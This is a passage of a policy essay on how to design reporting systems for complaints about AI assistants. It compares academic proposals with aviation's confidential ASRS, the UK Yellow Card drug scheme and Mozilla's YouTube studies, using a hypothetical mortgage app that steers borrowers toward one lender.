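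A developer knows exactly when it changed the model and can reverse the change within hours. But Dai and colleagues warn that a company that runs its own reporting system may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Automated monitors would probably miss a larger share of omissions, because omissions don't produce an error message.

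A business customer is sometimes best placed to notice a fault. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on software that writes up medical appointments, and their corrections to its notes. The hospital can't retrain the software, but it can press the supplier and warn its own staff. The firm behind the mortgage app would be less reliable at running a reporting system if it earned commission from Harrow Lane.

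Even an organisation without such an interest may never pool its complaints. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines an algorithm used by a municipality. The municipality passes each complaint to the caseworker already responsible for that person's case, and according to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. A fault affecting hundreds of residents could therefore be mistaken for unrelated disputes.

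*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems because they can punish companies that don't report. The same power deters people from volunteering their own mistakes. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputations.

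An independent body avoids most of these conflicts but may not last. Dai and colleagues note that foundations pay for many outside audits, which often end when the funding runs out. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists. But outsiders can get results without formal power. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, with directly affecting legislation.

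### The main proposals

Dai and colleagues call their design *aggregated individual reporting*. It has three components:

- people report specific experiences with a particular AI system;
- the operator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves;
- the operator acts when the combined reports meet some condition.

The mortgage app's operator might commit to rerunning the tests within a week if the share of complaints about missing lenders doubles from its usual level after an update. Without such a commitment, an operator can keep collecting reports and never act on them.

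Dai and colleagues leave many choices open. The operator has to decide whether relatives may report, whether to pay for reports that prove correct, how to adjust for groups that complain more readily, and whether weak evidence is enough to act on. It also has to decide whether to publish interim results, which might encourage people with similar experiences to come forward but could prompt false reports.

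*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should run, or help run, an adverse event reporting system like those for drugs and vehicles. It recommends five features: a clear list of reportable events, regular revision of that list, penalties balanced by legal protection, both mandatory and voluntary reporting, and access to the data. The list should start with a few severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm the agency.

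Wei and Heim give seven dimensions for comparing reporting systems rather than recommending a single design. The table below applies them to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and to a possible system for steering complaints.

| Dimension | Aviation system | Steering complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, with referrals to a regulator |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Users and relatives, to an independent body |
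| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and rights, including discrimination |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Anything from a suspicious answer to a loss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary for users |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential, so that staff can ask questions |
| Action afterwards | Alerts and shared data | Tests, alerts and shared data |

The fourth row matters because a form that accepts only reports of losses would turn away some of the best witnesses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A borrower who notices the missing lenders and goes elsewhere has had a near miss. That borrower has lost nothing but can describe the fault better than one who never noticed it.

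*Flaw disclosure*, the last of the four approaches, borrows from computer security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and a way to send one report to every company it concerns. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a form for such reports after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of those systems allowed anonymous reports, while eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53.

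FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw and requires six fields. It can send the report to whichever developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects. In the trials, security researchers reported flaws they had already found, so the trials don't show whether the borrower could complete the form. Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping people without technical knowledge report flaws.

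Dai and colleagues consider flaw disclosure useful but incomplete, because it doesn't require anybody to combine the reports or act on the pattern.

#### Mandatory or voluntary

The proposals differ on what companies should have to report. Gailmard and colleagues would require developers to report severe events and let users report the rest voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar mix. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) adds a separate channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that Dixon and Frase later argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents, including minor ones and near misses.

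A narrow list of reportable complaints is easier to enforce, but it would exclude the Harrow Lane complaint. The best argument for a broad list is that some harms look minor individually but are severe in aggregate. But a duty to forward every complaint would let a company overwhelm the regulator with reports. Requiring companies to publish the number of conversations and the number of complaints of each kind would reveal more with less effort.

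Wei and Heim point out that learning and punishment call for different designs. An engineer who has just found a tilt towards Harrow Lane will hesitate to tell an agency that might fine the company for it. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both may need two systems.

#### Public or confidential

Gailmard and colleagues favour public access to reports, partly because outsiders have used public data to find drug risks that regulators had missed. Bommasani and colleagues would let companies report confidentially to the government, which could then share anonymised findings with other developers. FLARE-AI lets reporters choose where to send their reports and stores nothing centrally, so a report's usefulness depends on that choice.

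Whether to publish a report should depend on what it contains. Publishing a working method for stealing users' data before anyone has fixed the weakness would help thieves. But disclosing that 40 people say an app omits cheaper lenders carries little risk, apart from attracting imitators, and lets others test the claim. The borrower's transcript should stay private in either case.

### Confidential reports in aviation

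In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which had no system for warning other airlines.

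The US government opened ASRS in April 1976 to close that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, and NASA runs it as a neutral third party with no power to punish pilots. Anyone may file a report, though most people who file one work in aviation.

Reporting can protect a pilot from a penalty, within limits. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the pilot must send the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it, and must not have been found in violation in the previous five years. The violation must also be unintentional. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, according to *Report a Safety Issue*, a page from GAJSC, an American aviation safety committee.

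NASA's staff can phone a reporter to ask questions before they remove identifying details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's contact details, according to doc.surf's *aviation safety reporting system*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article. This lets staff talk to the reporter without keeping a permanent record of who the reporter was. In the Harrow Lane case, staff could use one such call to find out which app the borrower used.

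The system received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, and NASA says that nobody's identity has ever been breached. By September 2017, according to NASA, it had received about 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 alert messages:

1,485,000 ÷ 6,350 ≈ 234 reports per alert

Most reports therefore don't lead to their own alert. They are still useful, because NASA puts de-identified reports in a public database that researchers and accident investigators can search.

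#### What depends on pilots

Immunity is valuable to pilots because they are often reporting their own errors, but the borrower has broken no rule and so doesn't need it. An equivalent protection in AI would have to cover the engineer who discovers a bad instruction, or the support agent who realises that the company has mishandled a complaint.

Pilots are also trained to recognise a problem. A pilot at the wrong altitude can check the altimeter against the controller's instruction, but the borrower has nothing to check three polite answers against. So a reporting system for AI could copy NASA's independence, its calls to people who file reports, and its alerts, but it shouldn't expect users to detect faults as pilots do.

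US railways struggled to copy the model. They set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, which compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, would be more willing to take part. Aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. An independent body that takes reports directly from users could start work without the companies' permission, but it would need their cooperation to read the logs.

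### Patients' reports to the Yellow Card scheme

The UK's Yellow Card scheme is a closer comparison, because it began accepting reports directly from patients in 2005, after decades of relying on professionals. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011) compared the two groups in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'*. Patients sent 5,180 (about 20%) of the 26,129 reports between October 2005 and September 2007.

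Similar proportions of the patients' and professionals' reports described a serious reaction. Patients typically listed three suspected reactions per report, compared with two for professionals, and they wrote more about how a reaction had affected their work and family life.

Combining patients' reports with professionals' produced more potential signals than using the professionals' alone. These included 47 serious reactions missing from the official drug information. Some signals from the professionals' reports disappeared in the combined data, probably because the extra reports changed the comparison group, but the evaluation found that more appeared than disappeared. A potential signal isn't a confirmed reaction, so the 47 don't measure how many new dangers patients discovered, but they are good evidence that excluding patients would have lost information worth checking.

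*The value of patient reporting to the pharmacovigilance system* (Inácio, Cavaco and Airaksinen, 2017) later reviewed studies from several countries and similarly concluded that patients contribute information about new drug reactions and about how severely known ones affect people's lives.

A reporting desk for AI should accept lay reports from the start and analyse them both separately and together with experts' reports, in case one group's reports hide signals in the other's. It will also have to advertise. In a survey for the Yellow Card evaluation, fewer than one in ten British adults had heard of the scheme, which was then more than 40 years old.

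The comparison still overstates how well AI users can notice harm, because they have no symptom to alert them and no leaflet of possible reactions to check. The Yellow Card results show that ordinary people can usefully describe harm they have noticed, but the results don't cover harm that people don't notice.

### Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected its own records instead of depending on a company's. Its RegretsReporter browser extension let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and recorded how they had reached each one. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people took part, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports (McCrosky and Geurkink, *YouTube Regrets*, 2021).

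YouTube's recommendations accounted for 71% of the reported videos. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, and the rate of regret was 60% higher in countries where English isn't a primary language. A company that tested mainly in English might have missed that difference.

Only 4.4% of the participants ever sent a report:

1,662 ÷ 37,380 ≈ 4.4%

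These people had installed a tool for reporting, so we should expect a low rate of reporting among ordinary users. The volunteers were also unusually concerned about YouTube, and "regret" can mean anything from exposure to dangerous advice to a wasted evening. Researchers reviewed the reported videos and judged that about 12% broke YouTube's rules or came close enough that YouTube shouldn't recommend them.

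YouTube responded publicly but never said the study had led to particular changes. Dai and colleagues count this as a weakness of outside reporting, since nobody can tell how much the study achieved. They still think the statistics helped by making it harder to dismiss users' experiences as isolated anomalies.

Mozilla's second study is a better model for detecting steering that users don't notice. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested whether YouTube's controls stopped unwanted recommendations. The extension added a button to each video and randomly varied which signal, if any, the button sent to YouTube. This let the researchers measure each control's effect without relying on users to notice it. Among 22,722 participants, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

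A browser extension could similarly collect volunteers' mortgage questions and list the lenders named in each answer. But conversations with an assistant can be far more private than a list of videos, and the extension couldn't record conversations in a phone app. A large enough collection could still reveal omissions that no individual volunteer would report.

### Objections to a public system

The simplest objection to a public system is that it would cost too much. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting will cost billions of dollars over ten years, but they reply that the benefits probably exceed the costs. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government can start small, without a new agency or massive spending.

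A rough calculation supports the case for starting small. The earlier example produced 11,260 reports about an assistant with 50 million users. If staff spend 15 minutes reading each one and work 1,600 hours a year:

11,260 × 0.25 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 1.8 staff

The campaign that raised the total to 50,460 would require about eight people. Investigations need more expensive people, but the operator can limit how many investigations it runs. The objection is therefore stronger against a promise to investigate every complaint than against a system that reads them all and investigates some.

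Privacy is harder to protect. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. Longpre and colleagues reduce the risk by letting people create a report on their own computers and choose who receives it. But an operator that stores nothing can't look for patterns. A reasonable compromise is for the independent body to store a short coded description of each complaint while the transcript stays with the user or the company. Staff would ask for the transcript only if they decided to investigate, and would delete their copy afterwards.

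Wei and Heim also warn that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if a plaintiff's lawyers can obtain every complaint and internal test. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and haven't been wilfully negligent. There is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting, though only from what people say they would do. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

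If the law protected too much, the borrower would be left without evidence. It could shield the report but leave the underlying chats and instructions available to a court, and require companies to keep both for a fixed period. The law would need very careful wording. When some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

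The most serious objection is that a regulator that receives complaints about slanted answers can choose which ones to pursue and so impose its own idea of neutrality on every assistant. Critics of the FTC's proposed policy fear this, but the danger extends beyond one country or party. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to offer users a complaint channel. The same rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, so a channel for safety complaints can also be used for censorship.

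Separating the people who receive complaints from those who punish companies would reduce this danger. Under the aviation model, the independent body would choose its investigations by published rules, and the regulator could see the results but not choose what to investigate. For political complaints, the body could measure and report how answers differ between versions or between opposing requests, without ruling on which answer was neutral.

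Whoever funds a separate body can still put pressure on it. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some pilots worried about cuts when NASA asked for comments on ASRS in 2025, though a pilots' association had heard that the review was routine. A levy on AI companies, fixed for several years at a time, would be harder for a government or a company to use as a threat than an annual grant.

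### A workable division of labour

The arrangement below is a synthesis of these proposals and examples. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

| Who | Job |
|---|---|
| Business customer | Put a report button in the product, record which instructions applied, and pass on complaints about the model |
| Developer | Keep old versions and logs, test complaints, reply to users and publish usage figures |
| Independent body | Take reports from anyone, phone reporters, compare products, run its own tests and publish anonymised data |
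| Regulator | Enforce reporting of severe events, record-keeping and accurate usage figures, and investigate cases the body refers |
| Outside researchers | Search public posts, collect volunteers' conversations and check the body's findings |

The companies stay responsible for repairs because only they can make them. The independent body takes complaints that a company has ignored, as well as complaints from relatives and other people without an account. It would need usage figures from the companies because, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge, reports alone can't establish how large a risk is. A regulator would have to require and audit those figures, since a company could make its complaint rate look lower by overstating its number of conversations.

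Researchers can also look for problems that nobody has reported to the body. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of public posts about AI into categories of harm. The software can detect a new concern as soon as people post about it, whereas incident databases often don't include one until the press has covered it. The body could use such searches to decide what to test, as long as it didn't treat the number of posts as a measure of harm.

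If the borrower pressed the report button in the mortgage app, the complaint would go to the firm behind the app and, with the borrower's consent, a coded copy would go to the independent body. Suppose the body already had 30 similar reports about that app and almost none about two other mortgage apps that run on the same model and have as many users. That would suggest the problem came from the app's instructions or its rate tool, not the model. The body could ask the firm for the instructions and run the same mortgage questions through all three apps. If the firm refused, the body could publish the test results and refer the case to the regulator, which could demand the instructions.
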